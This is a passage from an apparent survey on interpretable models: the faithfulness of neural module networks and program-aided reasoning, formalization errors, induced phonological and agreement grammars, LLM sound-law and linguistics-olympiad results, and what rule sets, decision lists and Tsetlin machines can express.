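In their image task, software proposes boxes around objects. A step such as "find dogs" gives each box a probability and selects those above 0.5. Experts drew the boxes that each step should have selected. A selected box counts as correct if the area it shares with an expert's box is more than half of their combined area. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the step found. If an image contains three dogs and "find dogs" selects two of them and a cat, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

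The worst results came from a counting step that had access to the image as well as the probabilities from earlier steps. In one case it correctly counted three objects even though the output of "find" was meaningless. The researchers tried two simpler designs. One adds up the probabilities, so it can give the right total only if the earlier steps are correct. But it would count twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object, and an object with two overlapping boxes as two. The other is a network with fewer than 300 parameters that learns to correct both problems without access to the image.

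| Counting step and training | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible network that sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum of probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small network | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small network, rest of sentence hidden from each step | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small network, "find" and "filter" trained separately first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small network with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

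Training "find" and "filter" separately, on another dataset with labelled objects, improved faithfulness without reducing accuracy. Hiding the rest of the sentence from each step, to prevent it from performing another step's function, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when used alone. In one example with the whole sentence visible, "find llamas" selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the sentence was about llamas eating and these were not eating.

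For questions about written passages, each step spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. Annotators marked the phrases s₁ to s_N that the step should select, and the faithfulness error is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j\in s_i}p_j$$

where p_j is the probability on word j. With two correct phrases, an error of 6.5, the best average in the study, would mean that each phrase received only about 4% of the probability. A few very bad cases can dominate an average like this, but the steps were clearly still far from doing what their names describe.

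Some of these programs could include a step called "extract-answer", which predicts the answer directly. A program with only this step is easy to read but doesn't explain how the answer was reached. Removing the step lowered the average error from 9.5 to 6.9, but it also lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8, because the remaining steps could not express everything the questions required.

More faithful intermediate steps sometimes helped the network answer new kinds of question. Subramanian and colleagues trained it on passage questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on questions about minimums and "less than". Direct training on the intermediate steps raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. On images, greater faithfulness did not help, and the least faithful network tended to do best on new combinations of steps.

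### Language models that write code or logic

PAL avoids the problem of misnamed steps by using ordinary Python. Gao, Madaan and colleagues tested it on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, using Codex, a language model trained on code. They also made a harder version by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought prompting, the main alternative, has the model reason in prose before it answers.

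| Method | GSM8K | With large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Most of the advantage with large numbers comes from having the interpreter do the arithmetic. In 16 of 25 cases that the researchers examined, the model wrote almost the same prose for the large numbers as for the small ones. The interpreter is essential, since Codex solved only 23.2% of the GSM8K problems when it had to write the program and also work out its result. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) similarly reports that several models did much better on mathematics and logic when a solver carried out their formal plans than when they did so themselves. Codex is several generations old and current models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so running the program probably adds less accuracy now, although the link from program to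 answer is just as faithful.

Readable variable names made the programs more accurate, although they don't affect how Python runs the code. When the prompt's examples used names like `a` and `b` instead, the solve rate fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought in the same comparison. Adding comments to explain the meaningless names raised it to 69.0%. Readable names seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for, but a reader can't assume they are accurate, because Python does not check that a variable called `left` holds the money Olivia has left.

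Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) designed the method in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* mainly for faithfulness, because the prose in ordinary chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter or a planning program, computes the answer from the chain. This was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 datasets, with relative gains ranging from 3.4% on planning to 21.4% on working out how people are related. The University of Pennsylvania's project page lists the interpretability of the translation stage as the remaining challenge. Making that stage interpretable would require evidence from inside the language model, for example a program recovered from its weights.

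*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak et al., 2023) has the language model describe the problem instead of writing out a method for solving it. If a blue book stands to the right of a yellow one on a shelf of five, the model writes that each position is a number from 1 to 5 and that the blue book's number is larger than the yellow book's. A solver then searches for positions that satisfy all the conditions. This suits puzzles that require trying out cases, because such a search is awkward to write as a sequence of steps. But it explains less to the reader, because the formula states the problem and doesn't contain the solver's reasoning. A last component, which may be another language model, turns the solver's output into an answer and could introduce new errors.

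The table shows their results with GPT-4, in percent.

| Dataset | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Formulas that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial deduction problems) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter (artificial deduction problems) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| FOLIO (logic problems written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 | 87.6 |
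| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

On PrOntoQA, every formula ran but 17% of the answers were wrong, while chain of thought was almost always correct. The solver is deterministic, so the errors probably came from translating the problems into formulas.

On the law school questions, Logic-LM fell back on chain of thought about two-thirds of the time because the formula would not run. The solver correctly answered only about 20% of all the questions, less than half of the 43% that the system got right. No formula produced the other correct answers, so the guarantee of faithfulness doesn't apply to them, and a user would need to know which method produced each answer. *Once Upon an Input* (2025) makes the choice of method explicit. The model rates ten criteria, such as whether code would be more reliable than prose, before it decides whether to write a program,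 but these ratings come from the same opaque model.

### Programs that run but misstate the question

Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning in their system is faithful as long as the formulation is correct. More precisely, the formula faithfully explains the answer whether or not it is correct, but a wrong formula explains an answer to a different question. In one of their examples, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote Dan > Eve, and the solver then derived its answer correctly from that false premise.

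When text is translated into logic, a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong symbol, because every line of the formula can still match the text. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that any person who reads a book gains knowledge, followed by the fact that Harry read *Walden*. People conclude that Harry gained knowledge. A literal translation leaves out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, so the solver returns "uncertain".

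*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows the usual practice of reporting both how many programs run and how many of those give the right answer. Feedback from the solver mainly improves the first number, because error messages can identify ungrammatical formulas but not formulas that misrepresent the question. When Logic-LM returned the solver's error messages to GPT-4 for another attempt on FOLIO, the share of formulas that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy among them went from 80.4% to 79.9%.

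This kind of repair can even make a translation less faithful. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs, step by step, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices whose sizes don't fit. The Lean version would not compile with the error, so the system's repair loop corrected it, and the computer then checked a step that the student hadn't written. A low overall error rate could hide this problem, since most steps are correct and the system misrepresents incorrect steps, which most need checking, more often.

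*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction", where an invalid step becomes a true formal statement. In "error induction", a valid step becomes a false one, and "semantic drift" covers other changes of meaning. Running the program can't reliably detect any of them. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same point about formal statements that a computer can prove but have the wrong meaning. It proposes generating test statements from the original text and translating them too. A proof assistant then determines how they relate logically to the formal statement, and these relations are compared with those the original text implies. This tests meaning more directly than a successful run, but a model also translates the test statements, so it could make the same mistake in both.

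### Whether the program did the work

A program can also represent the question correctly without computing anything. For the bagel problem, a language model could work out the answer in prose and then write `answer = 8`. Python would return 8, and the link from program to answer would be as faithful as before, but the language model would have done the calculation.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) describes a way to audit programs written for constraint problems, such as scheduling. The audit distinguishes programs that print an answer without computing it from programs that compute the answer but contain some decisions the model had already made in prose. It also checks whether the model reaches a complete answer in prose before the program begins and, if so, whether the program's output matches that answer. A mismatch suggests that the program did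 its own computation, but a match is harder to interpret because the model could solve the problem in prose and then write a program that solves it again.

Other work checks whether a program does what people or models would expect. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) examines whether programs use the appropriate mathematical concept, such as Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors. A program that tries every possible divisor gets the same answer and is an equally faithful account of how that answer was produced. The test therefore measures whether people would recognise and trust the method, not whether the program produced the answer.

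*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes FLARE, in which a language model writes a program in the logic language Prolog and then simulates running it. The answer comes from the simulation, so it may not follow from the program. To check this, the researchers run the program in Prolog and measure how much the text of the real search overlaps with that of the simulated one. They leave out programs that cause errors, so the score covers only cases with a real search to compare.

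Prose that accompanies a program needs to be checked separately. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, to explain code while matching their internal representations to the results of an automatic checker. The representations matched almost perfectly. The explanations were fluent but described algorithms different from those in the code, and they gave the correct running-time category only about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three categories. The training had not rewarded correct explanations. Current models are far more capable and would presumably do much better, but a reader who wants to know how a program reached its answer should still rely on the code rather than the description.

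Readers can do some of this checking themselves for short programs by changing a number and rerunning the program. If Olivia starts with $30, the bagel program returns 15, while the program `answer = 8` still returns 8.

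## Inducing the sound and grammar rules of a language

An induced program can express the rules that explain data about a language, such as how speakers form plurals or which words must agree in gender. Linguists have written such rules by hand since the 19th century, so researchers can compare an induced rule with an expert's analysis of the same data. Rules about spam or film reviews rarely have an expert analysis to compare against.

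### A grammar as a program

Ellis, Albright and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction*, studied how the sounds of words change when prefixes and suffixes are added. Their system receives pronunciations paired with meanings, such as /kæts/ with "cat, plural". It returns a lexicon of stems, prefixes and suffixes, and an ordered list of rules that turn combinations of these into pronunciations.

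The English plurals /kæts/, /dagz/ and /hɔrsəz/ ("cats", "dogs", "horses") seem to have three different endings. A grammar can derive all three from the suffix /z/ with two rules:

```
1.  nothing → ə  /  [strident] _ z #
2.  z → s        /  [unvoiced] _ #
```

The part after the slash gives the context. The blank marks where the change happens, and # marks the end of the word. Rule 1 inserts /ə/ between a strident (hissing) sound such as /s/ and a final /z/. Rule 2 turns a final /z/ into /s/ after an unvoiced sound such as /t/.

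| Stem and suffix | After rule 1 | After rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| kæt + z | kætz | kæts |
| dag + z | dagz | dagz |
| hɔrs + z | hɔrsəz | hɔrsəz |

The order matters. If rule 2 came first, it would turn /hɔrsz/ into /hɔrss/, and rule 1 would find no /z/ to act on.

### Choosing the shortest grammar

Many grammars can produce the same words. To choose among them, the system uses description length, as RIPPER does. Here, description length is the number of bits needed to write the grammar down.

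Suppose each symbol takes 6 bits, enough to pick one of 64. The suffix has one symbol, rule 1 has five and rule 2 has four, so the plural grammar takes 60 bits. We could instead write out the ending of every noun, or write the three endings once, for 24 bits, and then use log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per noun to choose one. The table compares the total bits for equal numbers of nouns like "cat", "dog" and "horse". It leaves out the stems, which take the same number of bits in all three methods.

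| Nouns | Every ending written out | Endings written once, one choice per noun | Suffix and two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 bits | 29 bits | 60 bits |
| 9 | 72 bits | 38 bits | 60 bits |
| 30 | 240 bits | 72 bits | 60 bits |

With three nouns, the rules take up more space than they save. At 23 nouns, they become the shortest way to describe the data, and they also predict the plural of a noun that isn't in it. The saving depends on rules that can refer to a class of sounds. If a rule could name only single sounds, the grammar would need separate rules for nouns ending in /t/, /k/, /p/ and so on.

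The method is Bayesian because it treats a grammar of n bits as having a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter grammars are more probable before the system sees any data. Ellis and colleagues also require the grammar to reproduce the data exactly, and don't let it store whole words. For rules r and lexicon entries ℓ, the system therefore looks for

$$\min\;\sum_{k}\text{bits}(r_k)+\sum_{\ell}\text{bits}(\ell)\quad\text{such that the grammar produces every observed form}$$

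Every acceptable grammar fits the data perfectly, so Ellis and colleagues measure fit by the length of the stems instead. A rule that captures something the stems have in common makes them shorter, because it no longer has to be stored in each one. The best grammar is the one whose rules and affixes save more bits in the stems than they take up.

This can reward accidental patterns. In one Polish textbook problem, every stem happened to have the vowel /o/ or /u/. One of the grammars on the system's list of best trade-offs leaves a vowel out of the stems and inserts it by rule. That grammar is readable and reproduces all the data, but its rule only reflects which words the textbook author chose. The system ranked the correct grammar first.

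### Results on textbook problems

In principle, a constraint solver can search all grammars up to a given size and prove which is the shortest. Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum had used a solver to recover some English word endings in *Unsupervised Learning by Program Synthesis*. But the search time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the 2022 system builds its grammar gradually. It finds words that the current grammar gets wrong, searches for the smallest change that accounts for them, and repeats. This method doesn't guarantee the shortest grammar, and it still took an average of 3.6 hours per problem.

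The researchers tested the system on 70 problems from phonology textbooks, covering 58 languages. They compared its stems with the correct ones, which can differ from anything a speaker says. In Serbo-Croatian, for example, "clear" is /yasan/ in the masculine and /yasna/ in the feminine. The correct stem is /yasn/, and a rule inserts /a/ between two final consonants. The system got all the stems right in 60% of the problems and most of them right in 79%. SyPhon, a faster program that takes minutes, failed to solve 76% of the problems.

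The 60% figure may slightly overstate the system's performance. In 16 of the 70 problems, the task was to find which of two related sounds is the basic one, and the researchers gave full credit if the system found any rule that explained the alternation. If it passed all 16, it got every stem right in only about 48% of the other 54.

Correct stems don't guarantee correct rules, so the researchers also graded the rules for 15 random problems with the help of Albright, a linguist and co-author. When all the stems were correct, the system almost always found all the correct rules and rarely added others. Independent graders would have made this check stronger.

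Preferring short rules was not enough for the hardest problems. When the system solved each language separately, its rules were too specific for Koasati and too general for Turkish. Ellis and colleagues then had it learn rule templates from its own solutions to 30 problems and favor rules that fit them. Linguists already knew several of the 21 templates, including vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word become more alike. With the templates, the system solved an average of 31% more of each of the hardest problems.

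Textbook problems are also much cleaner than a real language. They contain at most a few hundred words and usually isolate a handful of patterns. A grammar that must reproduce every form can't account for an irregular plural like "mice" unless some rule derives it. The system also can't represent processes that copy part of a word, as in Tagalog.

### Agreement rules from annotated corpora

Rules about sentences need more data and have more exceptions, so researchers have used statistical methods that tolerate some errors. *Automatic Extraction of Rules Governing Morphological Agreement* (Chaudhary, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) uses treebanks, which are corpora annotated with each sentence's grammatical structure, to find which pairs of linked words must agree. For example, a Spanish verb must match its subject in number, but it matches its object only by chance.

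For each property, such as gender or number, a decision tree trained with CART predicts whether two linked words have the same value. Its only inputs are the part of speech of each word and the grammatical relation between them. Each leaf contains a group of similar pairs, and a statistical test determines whether the language requires the words in those pairs to agree.

The test starts from the agreement that chance would produce. If 90% of words are singular and 10% are plural, two unrelated words match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts O with the counts E expected by chance:

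$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

A leaf counts as required agreement if the p-value is below 0.01 and the effect size is above 0.5. The effect size threshold is needed because even tiny differences are statistically significant in a large corpus. With two outcomes and N pairs, the usual effect size is √(χ²/N).

This threshold makes some rules impossible to find. Suppose all 100 pairs in a leaf agree, and chance predicts 82. Then χ² is 18²/82 + 18²/18 ≈ 22 and the effect size is 0.47, so even perfect agreement fails the test, and more data wouldn't help. A leaf can pass only if chance agreement is below 80%. (The paper prints the effect size without the square root, which would lower the limit to 67%.) The Catalan results fit this calculation. Catalan requires agreement in person, but 92% of the words marked for person were in the third person, and the method labelled every leaf as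 chance agreement. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the error to the skewed data, but the threshold seems equally responsible.

Linguists judged the 20 most common kinds of word pair for each of six properties. The method's labels matched their judgments 89% of the time for Greek, 78% for Russian and 66% for Catalan. Many of the errors were the opposite of the Catalan one. In Greek and Russian, two verbs joined by a conjunction must agree in person and number only if they share a subject. In the treebanks they often agreed even with different subjects, so the method reported that agreement was required. Only 15% of the agreeing pairs shared a subject, but the tree had no feature for whether they did. A linguist can find such a mistake without studying the tree because the rules are short and each comes with example sentences.

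Results were weaker in an automatic check on unseen sentences from all the treebanks, where the labels matched the test data 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that always answers "chance". This check correlated only moderately with the linguists' judgments (0.38 to 0.59), so neither figure should be relied on too heavily alone.

The method may be most useful for languages with little annotated text. For Spanish gender, a parser trained only on Portuguese yielded 93% of the rules that the full Spanish treebank did. *AUTOLEX* (2022) extends the approach to word order and case marking. It uses treebanks for 61 languages and adds features for word meaning.

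### Language models that write sound laws

Historical linguists write ordered rules to derive modern words from reconstructed ancestral ones. In the Tusom language, the word for "snail" developed from \*lin. First the final /n/ disappeared, then final /i/ became /ɯ/, which gave /lɯ/. If the vowel change had come first, it would not have applied to this word, because the /i/ wasn't yet final. Linguists say that the loss of /n/ "feeds" the vowel change. In the English plural, rule 1 "bleeds" rule 2 by removing the context rule 2 needs.

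Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics*, gave language models words from before and after a single sound law and prompted them to write the law in Python. The 85 laws came from the histories of four Polynesian languages and Huishu, a Tangkhulic language. A model passed on a law if any of its 20 attempts reproduced all the examples. GPT-4o's pass rate averaged 82.1% across the five languages, or about 78% across the 85 laws. The best open model went from 2.4% to 68.4% after training on artificial examples. An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Code Like a Linguist?* (2024), found that language models lagged behind existing automated methods but made up for some of those methods' weaknesses.

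The single-law task leaves out much of the difficulty, because the researchers supplied the intermediate forms. A linguist has only the oldest and newest forms and must work out both the laws and their order. *PBEBench* (Naik, Prakam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with random strings and find-and-replace rules. GPT-5 solved 72.4% of the problems that involved two to five rules. It repaired 99.7% of the sequences when given the correct rules in the wrong order, so finding the rules was harder for it than ordering them. Success rates were below 5% on the hardest problems, which had long sequences of rules. Newer models would probably do better, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

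These tests accept any program that gives the right outputs, even if it doesn't match how the language actually changed. In *PBEBench*, the models tended to write fewer and simpler rules than those that generated the data. Preferring short programs is reasonable when nothing else is known, but a language may have reached its present form through a longer series of changes.

### Rules graded by an olympiad jury

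The International Linguistics Olympiad gives secondary school students a few examples from an unfamiliar language and asks them to work out its rules. Jurors award points for the stated rules as well as for the answers. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx (2025), a doctoral student, reported that the model could not win gold. For *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), members of the official jury graded AI systems on the unpublished problems of the 2026 contest.

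| System | Jury score | Equivalent result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | gold medal (70.0 or more) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | silver medal (58.4 or more) |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | 20.3 | below honourable mention |
| Best entry that ran on one small GPU | 5.9 | bottom 5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth at the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* (2026) lists 14 gold medals among 255 participants. Prior knowledge of the languages probably explains little of this result, because removing their names and background information lowered the model's automatic score by only 3 points, well within the margin of error.

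The jurors found that the models' rules were often less coherent than those of human contestants. In a problem about colour terms in Yélî Dnye, Gemini gave an incorrect theory in its earlier explanations but the standard one when asked for it directly. In Komnzo, it divided two verb forms wrongly and then invented a sound change to reconcile them. Minimizing description length discourages both mistakes, because one grammar has to account for all the data and every extra rule makes it longer.

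The prompts required a separate explanation for each task, which probably encouraged the contradictions. Nobody ran the rules to produce the answers, whereas Ellis and colleagues derive every form from their grammars.

### Why these rules don't explain a neural model

The plural grammar fully explains how it produces /kæts/, but not how a neural model produces the same word. None of these studies fitted rules to a neural model's behaviour or changed anything inside one. When GPT-4o writes a sound law for Hawaiian, the law describes Hawaiian words, but how GPT-4o found it remains unknown.

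The choice between "a" and "an" shows how large this gap can be. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, which gives "an hour" but "a university". *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) notes that people readily extend this pattern to new words, which suggests they use a rule about sounds instead of memorising each case. A language model that writes both phrases correctly might represent the first sound of the next word, or it might have stored the right article for thousands of words. Correct answers on invented words could count against pure memorisation, but a model could get most of them right from spelling alone, so choosing between these explanations requires evidence from inside the model.

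## What each form can express and what it costs in accuracy

The toy classifier for film reviews is short as a rule set, a tree or a program, but many classifiers are short in only one of these forms. In another form, they may need hundreds of rules and become impossible to read. Shortening them usually introduces some mistakes, so a readable model's accuracy depends partly on whether its form suits the task.

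### Parity and majority votes

Parity is the standard example of a condition that rules and trees express badly. It is true if an odd number of n predicates hold. A rule for parity must test every predicate, because flipping an untested one would change the right answer but not the rule's output. Each rule therefore covers only one combination of truth values. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations make parity true, so a rule set needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. A tree needs a leaf for each of the 2ⁿ combinations.

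A majority vote is also long when written as rules, for a different reason. Suppose that 11 words each weakly suggest a positive review, and that a review is positive if it contains at least six of them. If a review contains exactly six, removing any one makes it negative, so the rule that covers this review must require all six. There are 462 possible groups of six, and each needs its own rule. A tree needs 462 positive leaves and, by the same argument, 462 negative ones. A weighted sum needs only a weight of 1 for each word and a threshold of 5.5.

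However, a weighted sum can't express parity, even for two predicates. For example, the greedy tree learner failed on four reviews ("good plot", "not bad", "bad plot" and "not good") in which a review is positive if it contains exactly one of "good" and "not". Suppose that a sum starts from b, adds g for "good" and n for "not", and predicts "positive" above zero. The two positive reviews require b + g > 0 and b + n > 0, so 2b + g + n > 0. The two negative reviews require b ≤ 0 and b + g + n ≤ 0, so 2b + g + n ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

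| Form | Parity of 10 predicates | At least 6 of 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 512 rules | 462 rules |
| Decision tree | 1,024 leaves | 924 leaves |
| Weighted sum of the predicates | impossible | 11 equal weights |
| Program | `sum(tests) % 2 == 1` | `sum(tests) >= 6` |

In sentiment classification, most reviews contain several weak and sometimes conflicting cues, which suit a weighted sum, but negation makes the effect of one word depend on another, which suits rules and trees. The many weak cues probably explain much of the gap between the linear model and the single tree in Singh and colleagues' tests on SST2. SLIPPER and the Tsetlin machine can handle both weak cues and negation because they add up the votes of rules. They can represent the 11-word vote with 11 one-word rules and still use a conjunction for "not good".

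A classifier rarely has to reproduce a vote exactly. Suppose that each of the 11 cues independently points to the right label 60% of the time. A rule set could take a majority vote among only some of them:

| Cues in the vote | Rules needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 64.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 68.3% |
| 7 | 35 | 71.0% |
| 9 | 126 | 73.3% |
| 11 | 462 | 75.3% |

The last 336 rules add only 2 points of accuracy. A person who wants a readable rule set might stop at 10 rules and give up 7 points.

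When there are many cues, approximating a majority vote can take far fewer rules than matching it exactly. The number of rules needed for an exact match grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n cues. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) describes a proof by O'Donnell and Wimmer that about exp(√n) rules, up to a constant in the exponent, are enough to match the vote on all but a fixed share of cue combinations. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives a construction in which the exponent is proportional to √n/ε for an error of ε, so halving the error doubles the exponent. Both results assume that every combination of cues is equally likely, which isn't true of real texts.

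The shortest approximation may also include conditions that a reader could easily mistake for errors. If every cue counts in favour of a label, the shortest exact rule set needs no negated conditions. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) points out that this is false for approximations, which can be much shorter if they require some of those cues to be absent.

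### Decision lists

RIPPER's ordered rules for more than two classes form a decision list, in which each rule has its own conclusion and the first one that fires gives the answer. A list for reviews might be:

1. not → negative
2. good → positive
3. great → positive
4. (otherwise → negative)

Every rule here has one condition. An unordered rule set would need two conditions per rule, as in "good" AND NOT "not", because no earlier rule removes the reviews that contain "not".

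Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, proved that this advantage is general. If each rule may have at most k conditions, decision lists can express everything that unordered rule sets with the same limit or trees of depth k can, plus some classifiers that neither can. A rule set can be turned into a list by putting its rules in any order and adding a negative default, and a tree by writing one rule for each path to a positive leaf. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false step in one of Rivest's proofs but proved a stronger theorem from which the original result follows.

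Lists are also relatively easy to learn. For any fixed k, an algorithm can find a list that fits the examples, if one exists, in time polynomial in the number of predicates. Rivest cites earlier work showing that unordered rule sets with a fixed number of rules (two or more) are not efficiently learnable in this sense unless P = NP. Allowing more classifiers makes learning easier here because a learner with more options is more likely to find a good one quickly.

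Using a decision list reduces the number of conditions in each rule, but not always the number of rules. Rivest's list for the parity of k predicates still has 2ᵏ⁻¹ rules before the default.

### Word order and composition

Predicates that test only which words are present can't distinguish "the film is good, not bad" from "the film is bad, not good", because both contain the same words. Even a large neural network couldn't label both correctly if these predicates were its only input. Kumar and colleagues note that this representation also loses numbers, punctuation and repeated words. In their medical notes, a rule could test whether a note mentions creatinine but not whether the value was high.

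Regular expressions can test order. For example, this one looks for "not" followed by "good", with at most two words in between:

```
not( \w+){0,2} good
```

The pattern matches "bad, not good" and "not a good film", but not "good, not bad". It also wrongly matches "not only good" and "not bad but good", because it checks where the words are rather than what "not" applies to.

A regular expression in the strict sense is equivalent to a machine that reads a text once and has a fixed number of internal states. Two states are enough to track whether "not" has occurred an odd or even number of times, so this kind of parity is easy to express, even though parity over many different predicates is hard to express. But no fixed number of states is enough to check whether a text of any length has more positive words than negative ones, because the difference can be arbitrarily large. The same limit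 applies to tracking clauses nested to any depth. For example, in "I doubt that the critics who denied it was good were right", a reader has to work out which clause each negative verb affects. A program can keep a counter or call a parser, but a long program may be harder to read than a list of words.

Access to word order may matter less on simple tasks than these examples suggest. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, it reduced CLIPPER's error only slightly, probably because many spam messages and single review sentences contain a word that makes the label obvious.

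### A Tsetlin machine with added vocabulary

Word predicates also miss synonyms. Gao, Yadav and colleagues tried to fix this for the Tsetlin machine without using a language model for predictions. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o divides each label into narrower reasons, such as "positive due to plot", and writes 200 texts for each. The first 50 are short and typical, the next 50 vary the sentence structure, and the last 100 introduce synonyms.
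2. A helper Tsetlin machine, with no negated conditions, learns to recognise each reason. The words that it includes most firmly form a group. The group for a good plot includes "story", "twist" and "engaging".
3. The helper predicts which reasons apply to each real text and adds words from their groups to the text's own words.
4. An ordinary Tsetlin machine learns from these enlarged word lists.

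The table shows accuracy in percent, except for Hallmarks of Cancer, where it shows F1. FastText is a simple model that averages learned word vectors. BERT is a pretrained neural network that represents each word using its context.

| Dataset | Plain Tsetlin machine | Guided Tsetlin machine | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film review sentences) | 75.6 | 85.2 | 80.1 | 94.0 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 90.6 | 92.1 | – | 93.5 |
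| AG News (4 topics) | 88.3 | 93.1 | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| R8 (8 news topics) | 96.2 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| R52 (52 news topics) | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| Hallmarks of Cancer (abstracts) | 77.4 | 81.9 | – | 82.9 |

The guided machine beats the plain one on every dataset. It also slightly beats BERT on R8 and R52, but fastText beats both there. News topics have distinctive vocabulary, so a model may gain little from understanding whole sentences. On SST2, where short sentences often depend on tone and negation, the guided machine closes about half of the plain machine's gap to BERT but remains 8.8 points behind.

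Gao, Yadav and colleagues took the scores for all the other models from earlier papers, which may have prepared the data differently. They averaged their own results over five runs, but the earlier papers gave no comparable measure of variation. They also didn't test the parts of the method separately, so some of the gain could come from weighting the clauses' votes rather than from the added words.

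BERT dates from 2018 and is now an old baseline. The four small language models in Grari and colleagues' study averaged 94.1% on IMDB reviews when prompted directly, slightly more than either BERT or the guided machine here. The studies may have used different test reviews, but the result suggests that comparisons with BERT understate the accuracy gap to current models.

The added words also make the explanations harder to trust. Gao, Yadav and colleagues give three examples that the plain machine got wrong and the guided machine got right:

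| Text | Some of the added words | Clause that fired | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A crazy ride with a twisted ending." | plot, twist, engaging | plot AND twist AND ending | positive |
| "Talks between the two nations collapsed over unresolved objections." | proposal, conflict, deal | proposal AND conflict | business |
| "There was no evidence of immunosuppression." | immune, suppression, evasion | immune AND suppression | immune evasion |

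None of these texts contains the words "plot", "proposal" or "immune". A clause that appears to test for "plot" also fires when the helper has assigned the text to a group that contains "plot". The sentence about talks between nations looks like world news, and the clause's only grounds for treating it as business news are words that the helper added. In the medical example, there was no evidence of immunosuppression, but the clause fires as if there had been. The helper can't learn an exception for "no evidence of" because it has no negated conditions.

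The system is still self-explaining, because both Tsetlin machines are readable and together compute the prediction. But a reader needs to see both the final clause and the words in the text that triggered the helper. Marking the added words, for example as "plot (inferred)", would at least show readers that they didn't come from the text.

### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain but was not based on any data. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. She writes that on such data, neural networks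 and large collections of trees often do no better than logistic regression or a decision list.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A learner called CORELS produced this list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. Age 18–20 and male → arrest within two years
2. Age 21–23 and two or three prior offences → arrest
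3. More than three prior offences → arrest
4. (otherwise → no arrest)

The list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. This is good evidence against buying an opaque score without testing a simple alternative. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret.

CORELS doesn't build its list greedily. It searches for the list that minimises

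$$\text{share of training examples misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, for example, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the examples to be worth including. Rudin argues that greedy learners can use 200 conditions where five would do. If a greedy learner does badly, it's hard to tell whether rules are unsuitable for the task or the search missed the good ones. She also asks whether it is fair to compare CART, which dates from 1984, with a recent neural network. CART produced many of the word trees in studies of text.

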